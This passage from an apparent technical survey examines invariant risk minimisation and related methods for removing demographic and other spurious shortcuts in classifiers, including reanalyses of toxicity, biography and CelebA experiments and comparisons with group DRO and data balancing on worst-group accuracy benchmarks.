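Recent theory suggests that contrast between environments matters more than their number. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, define a separation $\gamma$, roughly the largest gap between environments in the average value of a spurious feature among cases with the same invariant features. When $\gamma=0$, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. For one kind of shift, they find that the sample needed from each environment is proportional to

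$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of invariant dimensions and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. Doubling the number of regions halves the loans needed from each, and doubling the contrast between them cuts it to a quarter. The contrast has to reach every spurious direction, though. Two regions that differ only in their housing markets tell the lender nothing about first names.

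Zhou and colleagues also construct problems, some with only two environments, in which the data contain enough information but no fast algorithm can extract it, assuming that a certain sparse search problem is hard. An exhaustive search would succeed, but it takes exponential time. The result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that ordinary loan data are this difficult.

### Predictors that pass without being invariant

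IRMv1's penalty is weaker than the constraint it replaces. The gradient it penalises is zero whenever multiplying all predictions by a single number would not reduce the loss, which can happen because errors at different scores cancel out.

Kamath and colleagues found a simple case. Change the worked example so that $S$ agrees with the label in 90% of cases in both environments, and $G$ in 80% and 75%. For a predictor $aS+bG$, half the gradient is

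$$a^2+b^2-0.8a+m\,b\,(1.6a-1)$$

where $m$ is again the average of $GY$. If $a=0.625$ and $b=0.331$, this is zero whatever $m$ is. The blend therefore costs no penalty in any environment of this type, and it has a lower training risk than the best predictor that uses $S$ alone. Yet it is not invariant. Among cases that it scores at 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other.

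ERM on the same data gives $0.69S+0.25G$, so IRMv1 with a large penalty relies on the group marker more than ordinary training does. If the marker's agreement drops to 10% at test, the squared errors are 0.76 for the IRMv1 solution, 0.61 for ERM and 0.36 for $S$ alone. These errors are calculated from the predictions that Kamath and colleagues list. Kamath and colleagues report half the squared error, and their figure for ERM, 0.28, is slightly lower than those predictions imply. Adding environments fixes this problem only if the marker's average agreement falls to about 71% or less.

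The original example avoids this problem because, when $S$ agrees with the label only 75% of the time, no values of $a$ and $b$ that keep $G$ in the blend make the gradient zero for every $m$. Solving the equations for other rates shows that such a blend exists when $S$ agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time. A more accurate merit feature can therefore make IRMv1 worse. When Kamath and colleagues recoloured the MNIST digits to match their example, networks trained with IRMv1 and with ERM had about the same test error.

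Flexible models can also achieve a low penalty while still relying on spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a non-linear predictor that uses only the invariant features for inputs close to the training data, and all features for inputs further away. Almost all training cases fall in the first group, so the penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows. In a sufficiently different environment, the predictor behaves like ERM and can be wrong nearly every time if the spurious correlations reverse. The theorem establishes that such predictors exist and score well on the objective. It does not show that training would find one, but the penalty does little to prevent it.

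Large networks can also pass the invariance test by memorising the training labels. If a model reproduces every label exactly, its squared loss and gradients are zero in every environment, whatever features it used. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that CelebA, a common dataset of celebrity faces, has about 200,000 training images, while ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, has 11.4 million parameters.

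Raising $\lambda$ does not solve this, because samples are noisy. Suppose $S$ agrees with the label in 75% of cases in the population, but in 75.5% and 74.5% of cases in the lender's two samples. The gradients for $0.5S$ are then −0.01 and 0.01. These are small, but once $\lambda$ exceeds 2,500, the penalty on them is large enough that predicting 0 for everyone scores better than using $S$. Kamath and colleagues saw the same collapse in a three-environment example after moving the agreement rates by half a percentage point or less. They knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

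### When outcome rates differ

In an anti-causal task, such as reading X-rays, the label causes the input. The stable quantity is then how the disease looks, $P(X\mid Y)$, whereas IRM requires stability in what an image implies about disease, $P(Y\mid X)$. Grunenwald and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to show that these come apart when the disease is more common in one environment than another:

$$\frac{P^e(Y=1\mid X)}{P^e(Y=0\mid X)}=\frac{P(X\mid Y=1)}{P(X\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{P^e(Y=1)}{P^e(Y=0)}$$

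Here $Y=1$ means sick and $Y=0$ healthy. The last fraction, the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image, changes with the environment.

Suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at every hospital. At a hospital where 10% of patients are sick, 47% of those with the shadow have the disease. At one where half are sick, 89% do. The shadow is exactly what a radiologist would want the model to use, but IRM's condition rejects it. A constant prediction fails the condition as well, because the overall rates differ. (IRMv1 does accept the constant 0, since multiplying 0 by anything changes nothing.)

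The conflict disappears if the outcome rates match. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this on an anti-causal task, telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. They kept the classes balanced and planted words that tracked the genre. When they reversed the link between those words and the genre at test time, IRMv1 was right 73% of the time and ERM 15%. A hospital group could resample its training data so that every site has the same disease rate, but it would then have to adjust the scores to each site's real rate before using them.

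Hospitals that differ in their patients' age or sex will often differ in disease rates too. Comparing these hospitals would expose a demographic shortcut, but the different disease rates would also make legitimate signs of disease look unstable.

### Repairs

*Risk extrapolation*, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes what has to match. Instead of penalising gradients, it penalises the variance of the risk across environments. Zhao and colleagues write it as

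$$\sum_e R^e(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big[R^e(f)\big]$$

In the worked example, $0.7G$ has risks of 0.65 and 0.37, a variance of about 0.02, while $0.5S$ has zero variance. The method therefore selects $0.5S$ over $0.7G$ once $\lambda$ exceeds about 25. It also rejects the blend that IRMv1 wrongly accepts, which has risks of 0.30 and 0.33, but only with a $\lambda$ of about 300.

Risk extrapolation can fail where IRM does not. In the lender's equations from the first section, the rule that uses only debt has a squared error of 10 in one region and 20 in the other, because arrears are noisier there. A rule that relies on the neighbourhood index has an error of just under 1 in both. Risk extrapolation would choose the neighbourhood rule at every value of $\lambda$. It is therefore a sensible repair only when there is reason to think the outcome is about equally predictable in every environment.

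*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a method in this family that minimises a high quantile of the risk across environments. As the quantile approaches the worst case, the method converges to the most accurate invariant-risk predictor (one with the same risk in every environment), if one exists. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the failures they found in both the linear and non-linear settings also apply to methods that penalise the variance of risks.

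*The information bottleneck*, which Ahuja and colleagues combined with IRM in 2021, penalises the information $\Phi$ retains, measured in practice by the variance of its output. It targets cases where the invariant features determine the label. If $S$ always agreed with $Y$, then $S+0.5G$ would classify every case correctly in every environment, and comparing errors would give no reason to drop $G$. The bottleneck favours $S$ alone because $S$ varies less than $S+0.5G$. It is less clear that this helps when the merit feature is imperfect and the marker adds real information in training, as in the worked example. Grunenwald and colleagues say the resulting guarantees for classification depend on more specific assumptions.

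Zhao and colleagues address memorisation by no longer applying the penalty directly to the network's parameters. An inner loop trains the network by ordinary ERM on a selected part of the data. An outer loop computes the IRMv1 objective on the full training set and adjusts the selection. There are far fewer examples to select than parameters to tune, so the network is less able to drive the penalty to zero by overfitting.

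### Demographic groups as environments

So far the environments have been regions or hospitals. At the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest using demographic groups instead. Zhao and colleagues do this, and show that it yields a familiar fairness criterion. With $A$ in place of $e$, IRM's condition becomes

$$E[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h,\,A=0]=E[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h,\,A=1]$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, this means that $Y$ is independent of $A$ given the features. If the model's score is that shared average, people with the same score have the same outcome rate in both groups, which is sufficiency. Li and Zhang (2024) likewise prove in *FAIRM* that a version of invariance gives calibration across groups, including groups absent from the training data, if the training groups are diverse enough.

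Sufficiency can be the right target. Zhao and colleagues cite a widely used algorithm for allocating extra medical care. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, and correcting this disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

But the condition enforces neither demographic parity nor equalised odds. The earlier lender, which scores applicants by income alone, has calibrated scores for both races, so with race as the environment both gradients are exactly zero. IRMv1 therefore leaves the model unchanged, and the racial gaps in approvals remain, both overall and among people who would repay.

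Li and Zhang's method is stricter and gives a different result here. It first discards any feature whose average square, or average product with the outcome, differs between environments, and then fits the most accurate predictor to the rest. If high income is coded as 1 and low income as 0, the average square is the share of people with high incomes. That share is 0.6 for White applicants and 0.4 for Black applicants, so the method discards income. It discards even a constant, because the groups default at different rates and the constant's average product with the outcome therefore differs between them. Li and Zhang's guarantee that some feature will pass assumes, among other conditions, that average outcomes are equal.

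Using groups as environments catches some shortcuts. If Black borrowers score a point higher on the neighbourhood index at the same level of arrears, a given index value implies different arrears for the two groups, so a model that uses the index in the same way for everyone violates the invariance condition.

With racial groups as the environments, IRM does not detect the use of race itself. Suppose the lender ignores income and gives every White applicant a default risk of 18% and every Black applicant 22%, the average for each group. Each score occurs in only one group, so there is nothing to compare across groups. Both gradients are zero, and the model passes even though it uses only race. With regions as the environments, the model would fail the exact condition, because the group averages in the second region were 19% and 21%. However, a difference that small would add almost nothing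 to IRMv1's penalty.

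## Testing invariant risk minimisation on demographic shortcuts

In theory, IRM drops a demographic marker if the marker's link to the label differs between environments and the model is too simple to satisfy the penalty while still using the marker. An experimenter can arrange both conditions, as Adragna and colleagues did in 2020 with online comments. They believed they were the first to try such a method on fair toxicity classification.

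### Comments that mention an identity

The data came from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million reader comments from news sites. Annotators rated each comment for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect strong enough to make someone leave the discussion. For about 450,000 comments, they also marked which of 32 demographic groups the comment was about. This label, the protected attribute, describes whom a comment is about rather than who wrote it. Of the comments about Black people, 28% count as toxic, compared with 11% overall, so a moderation model can learn to treat any mention of Black people as a sign of abuse.

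Adragna and colleagues built two training environments and a test environment from these comments. In each, half of the comments were toxic and half mentioned the chosen identity. Of the comments that mentioned it, 80% were toxic in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% were toxic in the test environment. A pretrained language encoder turned each comment into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression on those numbers predicted toxicity.

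| Identity | Test accuracy, ERM | Test accuracy, IRM | Equalised-odds gap, ERM | Equalised-odds gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 points | 29.8 points |
| Muslim | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 points | 32.5 points |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 points | 23.6 points |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 points | 25.0 points |

The equalised-odds gap compares comments that mention the identity with comments that do not. It averages the difference in how often the model flags harmless comments and the difference in how often it misses toxic ones.

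IRM was more accurate than ERM for three of the four identities, but it fell well short of what seems possible. Adragna and colleagues treat 80.3% as a rough ceiling, the accuracy of a model they trained and tested only on comments that mention no identity. For "Black", IRM's accuracy was just under a third of the way from ERM's to that ceiling. Random guessing would be 50% accurate, with no gap between groups.

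The published figures also show where the improvement came from. On held-out comments from the training environments, where mention and toxicity agree 85% of the time on average, ERM was right 85.3% of the time for "Black" and IRM 80.6%. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on comments that fit the training pattern and $b$ its accuracy on comments that break it. If $a$ and $b$ are the same in training and at test, then for ERM

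$$0.85a+0.15b=0.853,\qquad 0.10a+0.90b=0.482$$

This gives $a=93\%$ and $b=43\%$. The same calculation for IRM gives 85% and 55%. The differences between $a$ and $b$, 49 and 30 points, are close to the reported equalised-odds gaps, so the assumption seems about right. By this estimate, IRM still misjudged 45% of the comments that broke the pattern.

Most of IRM's ten-point accuracy advantage also depends on the link between mention and toxicity reversing at test. If the two were unrelated, accuracy would be 68% for ERM and 70% for IRM, based on these figures. The equalised-odds gap would still be 20 points smaller with IRM, so a moderation team might want IRM for that reason alone.

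Adragna and colleagues also report a smaller demographic parity gap for three of the identities, but that is hard to count as a success. In the test data, 10% of the comments that mentioned the identity were toxic, compared with 90% of those that didn't, so a perfect classifier would have had a gap of 80 percentage points.

One test checked whether IRM was ignoring the identity by giving both models an extra input indicating whether the comment mentioned it. When the identity was "Black", ERM's test accuracy dropped from 48.2% to 38.8%, while IRM's dropped only from 58.1% to 56.0%.

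Adragna and colleagues suspected that IRM was relying on comment length instead. They tried two simpler ways of turning a comment into numbers, adding up its word vectors and averaging them. The sum and the average point in the same direction, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. IRM's test accuracy, averaged over the identities, was 62.3% with sums, but with averages its accuracy was 50% in both training and testing. They concluded that length was the invariant feature. Length does not cause toxicity, and they expected it to predict toxicity less well on Twitter, which limits comment length.

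The comparison may not isolate the effect of length, though. Averaging also makes the inputs much smaller, so a model needs much larger weights to use them, and training penalised large weights. Insults should leave some trace in an average of word vectors, so length is probably not the only stable signal of toxicity.

The results are optimistic for two reasons. Adragna and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each method and kept the one with the best combined accuracy in the training and test environments. A moderation team could not do this because it would have no labelled comments from the test environment. The test labels also came from the same annotators as the training labels. If annotators rate comments about some groups too harshly, as earlier research on social media suggests, a model scores higher for reproducing that bias.

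### Planted shortcuts, biographies and actor names

Grunenwald and colleagues published a broader test in 2026. They used three text datasets, with the tasks of judging whether a book review is helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling thrillers from romances. In each, they created shortcuts by planting words that depended on the label, planting words that depended on a hidden common cause, or selecting examples so that an existing feature tracked the label. For the book reviews, the examples they selected were mostly helpful reviews with high star ratings and unhelpful ones with low ratings. They made the link between shortcut and label stronger in one training environment than in the other, and reversed it at test.

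IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM on the test data in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 points. On held-out data where the shortcut still worked, it was less accurate by 2 to 12 points. A user who applies IRM to a link that turns out to be stable will probably lose about that much accuracy.

The evidence on common causes is weaker than these main results suggest. Grunenwald and colleagues also tabulate test accuracy for four penalty weights and four levels of label noise. In all twelve common-cause cases, ERM is more accurate than IRMv1 at every penalty weight. For example, with news topics and 20% label noise, ERM scores 81% and the best version of IRMv1 scores 78%. This conflicts with the main results, where IRMv1 leads by 7 to 46 points on common causes, and with the accompanying text, which describes IRM as consistently better. Grunenwald and colleagues also used this table to choose the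 penalty weight for the main experiments, so they too tuned IRM on data with the link reversed.

One experiment tested a demographic shortcut that nobody had planted, using Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. Gender was not a separate input, but names and pronouns reveal it. The experiment paired professions in which most biographies describe men with professions in which most describe women, such as physician and nurse. In one training environment, 99% of the biographies had the typical gender for their profession, and in the other 80% did. In the test data, none did, so every physician was a woman and every nurse was a man.

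| Profession pairs | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney and paralegal | 8.4% | 47.1% |
| Physician and nurse | 35.0% | 83.6% |
| DJ and paralegal | 74.9% | 81.5% |
| Average of the five pairs with the most similar biographies | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| Average of the five pairs with the least similar biographies | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Average of all ten | 43.35% | 78.78% |

ERM relied on gender most when the biographies of the two professions differed little in other ways. Attorneys and paralegals had the most similar biographies of any pair, and even IRMv1 performed slightly worse than chance on them.

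These gains probably overstate what IRM would add on the original data. Grunenwald and colleagues mislabelled the profession in 25% of the training biographies, because otherwise the vocabulary predicts the profession so well that gender adds little. In a single run with six professions, ERM was still right 71% of the time after the reversal, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the gender cue.

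Names are a harder case because a pretrained language model already associates them with other things. Grunenwald and colleagues tested names in film reviews, replacing the actor named in 5% of them. Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. Inserting the misleading actor at test time cut ERM's accuracy from 75.9% to 57.4%. With a penalty weight of 100, IRMv1's accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 67.1%, but it was less accurate than ERM on unaltered reviews. A weight of 10 slightly improved overall test accuracy, from 73.9% to 74.5%, but the misleading name still lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

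The classifier still relied somewhat on names at the higher weight, even though overall accuracy dropped only slightly. The misleading actor lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 15 points and raised it on positive reviews by 5, so the changes partly cancelled in the overall figure. The classifier had started to treat Adam Sandler's name as a mild sign of a *good* review. First names that suggest race or sex also carry associations from pretraining, so an auditor checking for demographic shortcuts should test each label separately.

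All of these experiments froze the language encoder and trained only a single linear layer on top of it, with 768 weights for a two-way choice. This kept the comparison clean, but a model this small has little capacity to memorise its training data or to satisfy the penalty without being invariant, two failures that the previous section described for larger networks. Adragna and colleagues also used a linear classifier, partly because they expected simple models to absorb strong spurious correlations more readily and so benefit more from IRM. Neither test shows what happens when IRM trains a whole language model.

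### When nobody has labelled the environments

Many datasets arrive already pooled, with no record of which region or website each case came from. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose to work the environments out from the data. First they train an ordinary reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually by ERM, and freeze it. Then they look for the division of the data on which that model most violates IRM's penalty:

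$$q^*=\arg\max_{q}\sum_{e\in\{1,2\}}\Big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\Big\|$$

Here $q_i(e)$ is the probability of assigning case $i$ to environment $e$, and $N$ is the number of cases. Finally, they train a new model from scratch on the two inferred environments, using IRM or a similar method.

The worked example from the previous section shows why inferring environments can help. The predictor $0.7G$, which uses only the group marker $G$, had gradients of 0.14 and −0.14 in that example. If the reference model uses only $G$, the most revealing split puts the cases where $G$ agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The gradients for $0.7G$ become −0.42 and 2.38, and its penalty rises from 0.04 to about 5.8. The merit feature $S$ still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, so using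 it still incurs no penalty. On Colored MNIST, inferred environments of this kind led to 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for the environments supplied with the dataset.

Creager and colleagues also tested the method on US census records, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. They resampled the data so that 94% of men and 6% of women had high incomes in training, and swapped these rates at test. The rates were the same for Black and non-Black people, so the shortcut was sex alone, although the paper describes the subgroups by both race and sex. ERM's test accuracy was 31.1%, compared with 61.3% for a method that gives extra weight to difficult cases and 78.8% for IRM with inferred environments. The team tried each method 20 times on the test data and kept the best result.

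Their Civil Comments experiment used a more natural setting, since they did not reverse any link. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, rose from 61.6% with ERM to 67.0%, while average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.5%. The gain in worst-group accuracy came from balancing the two labels, and the procedure inferred nothing about identity. The reference model they ended up with gave every comment the same score, so the two "environments" were just the toxic comments and the non-toxic ones. The final stage then used a method that concentrates on whichever environment has the higher loss.

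Environment inference also needs the reference model to rely on the shortcut. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise in Colored MNIST below 10%, ERM learned the digits' shapes instead of their colours. The method then split the data by whether shape predicted the label, and the final model did badly.

A lender could easily run into the same problem. If debts predict default better than neighbourhood does, an ordinary model will rely mostly on debts. The inferred environments would separate borrowers whose debts predicted the outcome from those whose debts did not, and training for invariance would then discard debt as unreliable.

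### Why the data alone cannot settle it

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that no cleverer algorithm can fix this in general. Suppose a lender pools equal numbers of loans from two regions. Heavy debt goes with default in 75% of cases and a neighbourhood marker in 85%, and the two are independent among people with the same outcome. In numbers taken from Lin and colleagues, at least two different histories would produce exactly this file:

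| | Debt matches outcome | Marker matches outcome | Stable input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt causes default, and the marker reflects it | 75% in both regions | 80% and 90% | Debt |
| The marker causes default, and debt reflects it | 80% and 70% | 85% in both regions | Marker |

In the pooled file, both inputs match the outcome in 63.75% of cases, only debt in 11.25%, only the marker in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%, whichever history is true. With the region column, IRM could distinguish the two histories. Without it, any algorithm must return the same result for both, which will be wrong for at least one. Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled data of this general type, another process with different invariant features would produce the same distribution.

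They then built the second case with coloured digits, making colour the cause of the label and shape the by-product. Test accuracy was 80.1% for ERM and 84.7% for IRM with the true environments. Environment inference reached 17.8%, far below ERM, which makes no correction.

The way out is extra information. Lin and colleagues use an additional variable $Z$, such as the date or place of each record, and let the algorithm divide the data only according to $Z$. Write $X_v$ for the invariant features, $X_s^k$ for any one spurious feature, $\rho(Z)$ for a division based on $Z$, and $H$ for the lowest loss that any predictor can achieve with the given information. The method needs

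$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every } \rho$$

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some } \rho$$

The first condition means that $Z$ adds nothing about the outcome once the invariant features are known. The second means that some way of dividing the cases by $Z$ shows each spurious feature to be unstable. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, these conditions are sufficient and necessary when the task is to choose among named features. Creager and colleagues assign each case to an environment individually, which breaks the first condition.

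For a lender, the year of the loan might serve as $Z$, but not if the years include a recession in which the same debts led to more defaults. Race would not qualify if staff hid some White borrowers' defaults, because race would then affect the recorded outcome directly. To decide whether a variable qualifies, the lender needs causal knowledge from outside the data.

Lin and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, using a sample in which smiling was spuriously linked to gender. The algorithm did not see the gender labels, but it could use up to seven other labels, including blond hair, eyeglasses and high cheekbones.

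| Method | Lowest accuracy across test environments |
|---|---|
| ERM | 47.6% |
| Environment inference without extra labels | 50.5% |
| ZIN with one extra label | 47.6% |
| ZIN with four extra labels | 63.5% |
| ZIN with seven extra labels | 67.3% |
| IRM with environments based on gender | 75.0% |

Extra labels recovered most of the benefit of knowing gender, probably because several of them are proxies for it. The high cheekbones label is a doubtful choice, however, because smiling lifts the cheeks, and Lin and colleagues rule out variables that the outcome affects.

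### Environments that nobody constructed

In the tests where IRM clearly removed a demographic shortcut, researchers had varied the link between demographics and the outcome across training environments, then reversed it at test. Hospitals, regions and websites differ in ways researchers don't control, and this link may hardly change between them.

Results with such ready-made environments, some of which Grunenwald and colleagues review, are less encouraging. In 2021, Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but it helped more when they built the environments to differ in how common a known bias was. On WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, IRM had no consistent advantage over ERM.

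Lin and colleagues add an example without a demographic shortcut, in which models trained on older houses predict the prices of newer ones. With construction decades as environments, IRM had a slightly lower average squared error than ERM (0.446 against 0.476) but a slightly higher error on the worst test period. Their own method, which learned how to divide the data by construction year, reduced the average to 0.334. Construction year was useful, but dividing the data by decade was apparently a poor way to use it.

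For toxic comments, Adragna and colleagues suggest, but did not test, treating the sub-forums of a site such as Reddit as environments, since hostility towards a given group varies between them. Different rates of toxicity would not necessarily be a problem, because annotators judge toxicity from the text, so the relation between text and label can stay the same. Slang is more of a concern, because IRM would discard a word that is an insult in one forum and a joke in another, along with the mentions of identity.

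It is still unclear how much the demographic link has to vary in practice. In Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments with planted shortcuts, even a small difference between environments was often enough for IRM to start ignoring the shortcut, and larger differences helped more. But the datasets had between 70,000 and 101,000 training texts, and the researchers varied only the shortcut. Before training a model, a lender that records race can at least measure how much the link between race and default differs between its regions. If the difference is within sampling error, there is little variation for IRM to use.

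## Spurious-correlation benchmarks

Most studies of shortcuts use a few shared benchmarks rather than building new environments for every test. In these benchmarks, an attribute correlates with the label, and the dataset records that attribute for every case. Researchers can then compare IRM with methods that are not presented as causal.

### What an average hides

The main benchmark with a demographic attribute uses CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set models the task of saying whether a person has blond hair, with gender as the attribute that should not matter. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, count four groups among the 162,770 training photographs:

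| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

About 24% of the women are blond, but only 2% of the men. Suppose a model classifies women's hair perfectly and labels every man as not blond. On data with these proportions, it is right 99.1% of the time because blond men are less than 1% of the photographs, but it gets every blond man wrong. The benchmark's main score is therefore worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, which is zero for this model.

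Real models fail less completely. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM model that had an average accuracy of 94.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.8%. Another training method raised worst-group accuracy to 88.9%, but its average accuracy was 92.9%, so anyone comparing only the averages would have chosen ERM.

Sagawa and colleagues also made Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. ERM reached 97.0% accuracy on average and 63.7% on the worst group.

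WILDS includes a version of Civil Comments that keeps the original link between identity and toxicity. It labels mentions of eight identities, such as female, Black and Muslim. Idrissi and colleagues found that 16% of the training comments that mention one of these identities are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. This link is far weaker than the 80% and 90% in the constructed toxicity tests.

Few of these benchmarks contain a demographic shortcut. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assembles twelve datasets and classes four of them as having a spurious correlation. Of those four, only CelebA has a demographic attribute. In the other three, the spurious attribute is the background behind a bird, the surroundings of a cat or dog, or the hospital that took an X-ray. MIMICNotes, one of the other eight datasets, has a demographic attribute (gender) and a serious outcome, since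 models predict from clinical notes whether a patient will die. But gender and death are almost unrelated in it, so a model has hardly any shortcut to learn. Their association is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for gender and hair colour in CelebA and 0.87 for bird and background in Waterbirds.

### Training for the worst group

If the goal is to do well on the worst group, one can train for that directly. Write $R_g$ for the average loss in group $g$, $n_g$ for the number of training cases in it, $n$ for the total and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. ERM and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) then solve

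$$\text{ERM: }\ \min_\theta\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}R_g(\theta)\qquad\qquad\text{Group DRO: }\ \min_\theta\,\max_g R_g(\theta)$$

ERM gives the loss on blond men a weight of 0.9%. Group DRO starts with a weight $q_g$ on each group and adjusts it during training. At each step, it draws a case, multiplies the weight of that case's group by $e^{\eta\ell}$, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. Here $\ell$ is the loss on the case and $\eta$ is a small constant. It then updates the model on that case, scaling the update by the group's new weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence until the model improves on them.

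Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA with standard settings. Both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, because a large network can memorise its training data. Once the loss is near zero on every training photograph, the worst group's loss is near zero too. IRM's penalty vanishes under memorisation for the same reason. When a much stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorisation, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ERM.

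Group DRO needs the attribute for every training case, though not once the model is in use. Somebody therefore has to suspect the shortcut before training, and a lender would have to record race. IRM needs only the source of each case, but it cannot detect a link that is equally strong in every source. Group DRO can detect such a link, because a model that relies on a group marker gets every case wrong in the groups where marker and label disagree. CelebA comes as a single pool, so a researcher has to split it before using IRM. The obvious split is by gender, which requires much the same labels as group DRO.

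When group labels are available, an even simpler option is to cut every group down to the size of the smallest. Idrissi and colleagues, who include two of the four inventors of IRM, tried this, which left 5,548 photographs in CelebA (3% of the training set) and 224 in Waterbirds. They also tried keeping all the data and sampling the rarer groups or classes more often. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

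| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 61.3% |
| Sampling classes equally | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 67.5% |
| Sampling groups equally | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| Cutting groups to equal size | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 69.9% |

Discarding 97% of CelebA gave a score about one point below group DRO's, well within the variation between runs. On a fourth benchmark, MultiNLI, however, group DRO clearly beat the better of the two group-balancing methods, by 78.0% to 69.6%. The task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is a word such as "never", which occurs in only 7% of cases. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing is too drastic for such a mild shortcut, because losing useful data does more harm than the shortcut.

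### IRM against methods with no causal claim

The best-known comparison of IRM with ERM is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-invented IRM. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. None of the datasets involves a demographic attribute. Each model is trained on all of a dataset's domains but one and tested on the one left out. They trained 45,900 networks and chose each method's settings in three ways.

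| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| Cases from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

These accuracies are averages over the seven datasets, and group DRO used the domains as its groups. IRM beat ERM only when the researchers chose settings using the test domain. That lead came entirely from Colored MNIST, which IRM's inventors had designed, and where IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Without Colored MNIST, IRM's average would be 1.8 points below ERM's. When the researchers chose settings using held-out training data, IRM had no advantage even on Colored MNIST, scoring 51.8% to ERM's 52.0%.

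IRM was not unusually weak, since none of the other eight methods beat ERM's average by more than a point under any of the three rules. The WILDS results mentioned earlier show a similar pattern. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strength to a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning, and acknowledge that the other methods might also benefit from these.

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods. IRM was one of the 20, but they left it out of their main comparison, which withholds the group labels it needs. Averaged over the twelve datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM and 66.2% for the best method, which trains a network with ERM, then refits only the last layer on data balanced by class, since group labels are withheld.

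On CelebA, sampling blond and non-blond photographs equally often raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1%, even though the method used no gender labels. The gain cannot come from a weaker link between gender and hair color in the training data. After balancing, 65% of the women and 11% of the men are blond, so the odds of being blond are 15 times as high for women as for men, the same ratio as before. The model probably now labels more people of both sexes blond, which raises accuracy on blond men, the worst group. A higher worst-group score therefore does not prove that a model relies less on the shortcut.

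IRM worked on CelebA in Lin and colleagues' smiling task, but it used environments based on gender. A researcher who has those gender labels could simply balance the groups instead.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, methods that use gender labels had nearly solved the blond-hair task, and those without them were catching up.

| Method | Gender labels | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Source of figure |
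|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 47.7% | Jo and colleagues |
| Generative classifier | None | 69.4% | Li and colleagues |
| SAGE | None | 85.7% | Luo and colleagues |
| SSA | In a validation set | 89.8% | Jo and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Throughout | 89.3% | Jo and colleagues |
| SCER | Throughout | 91.4% | Park and colleagues |

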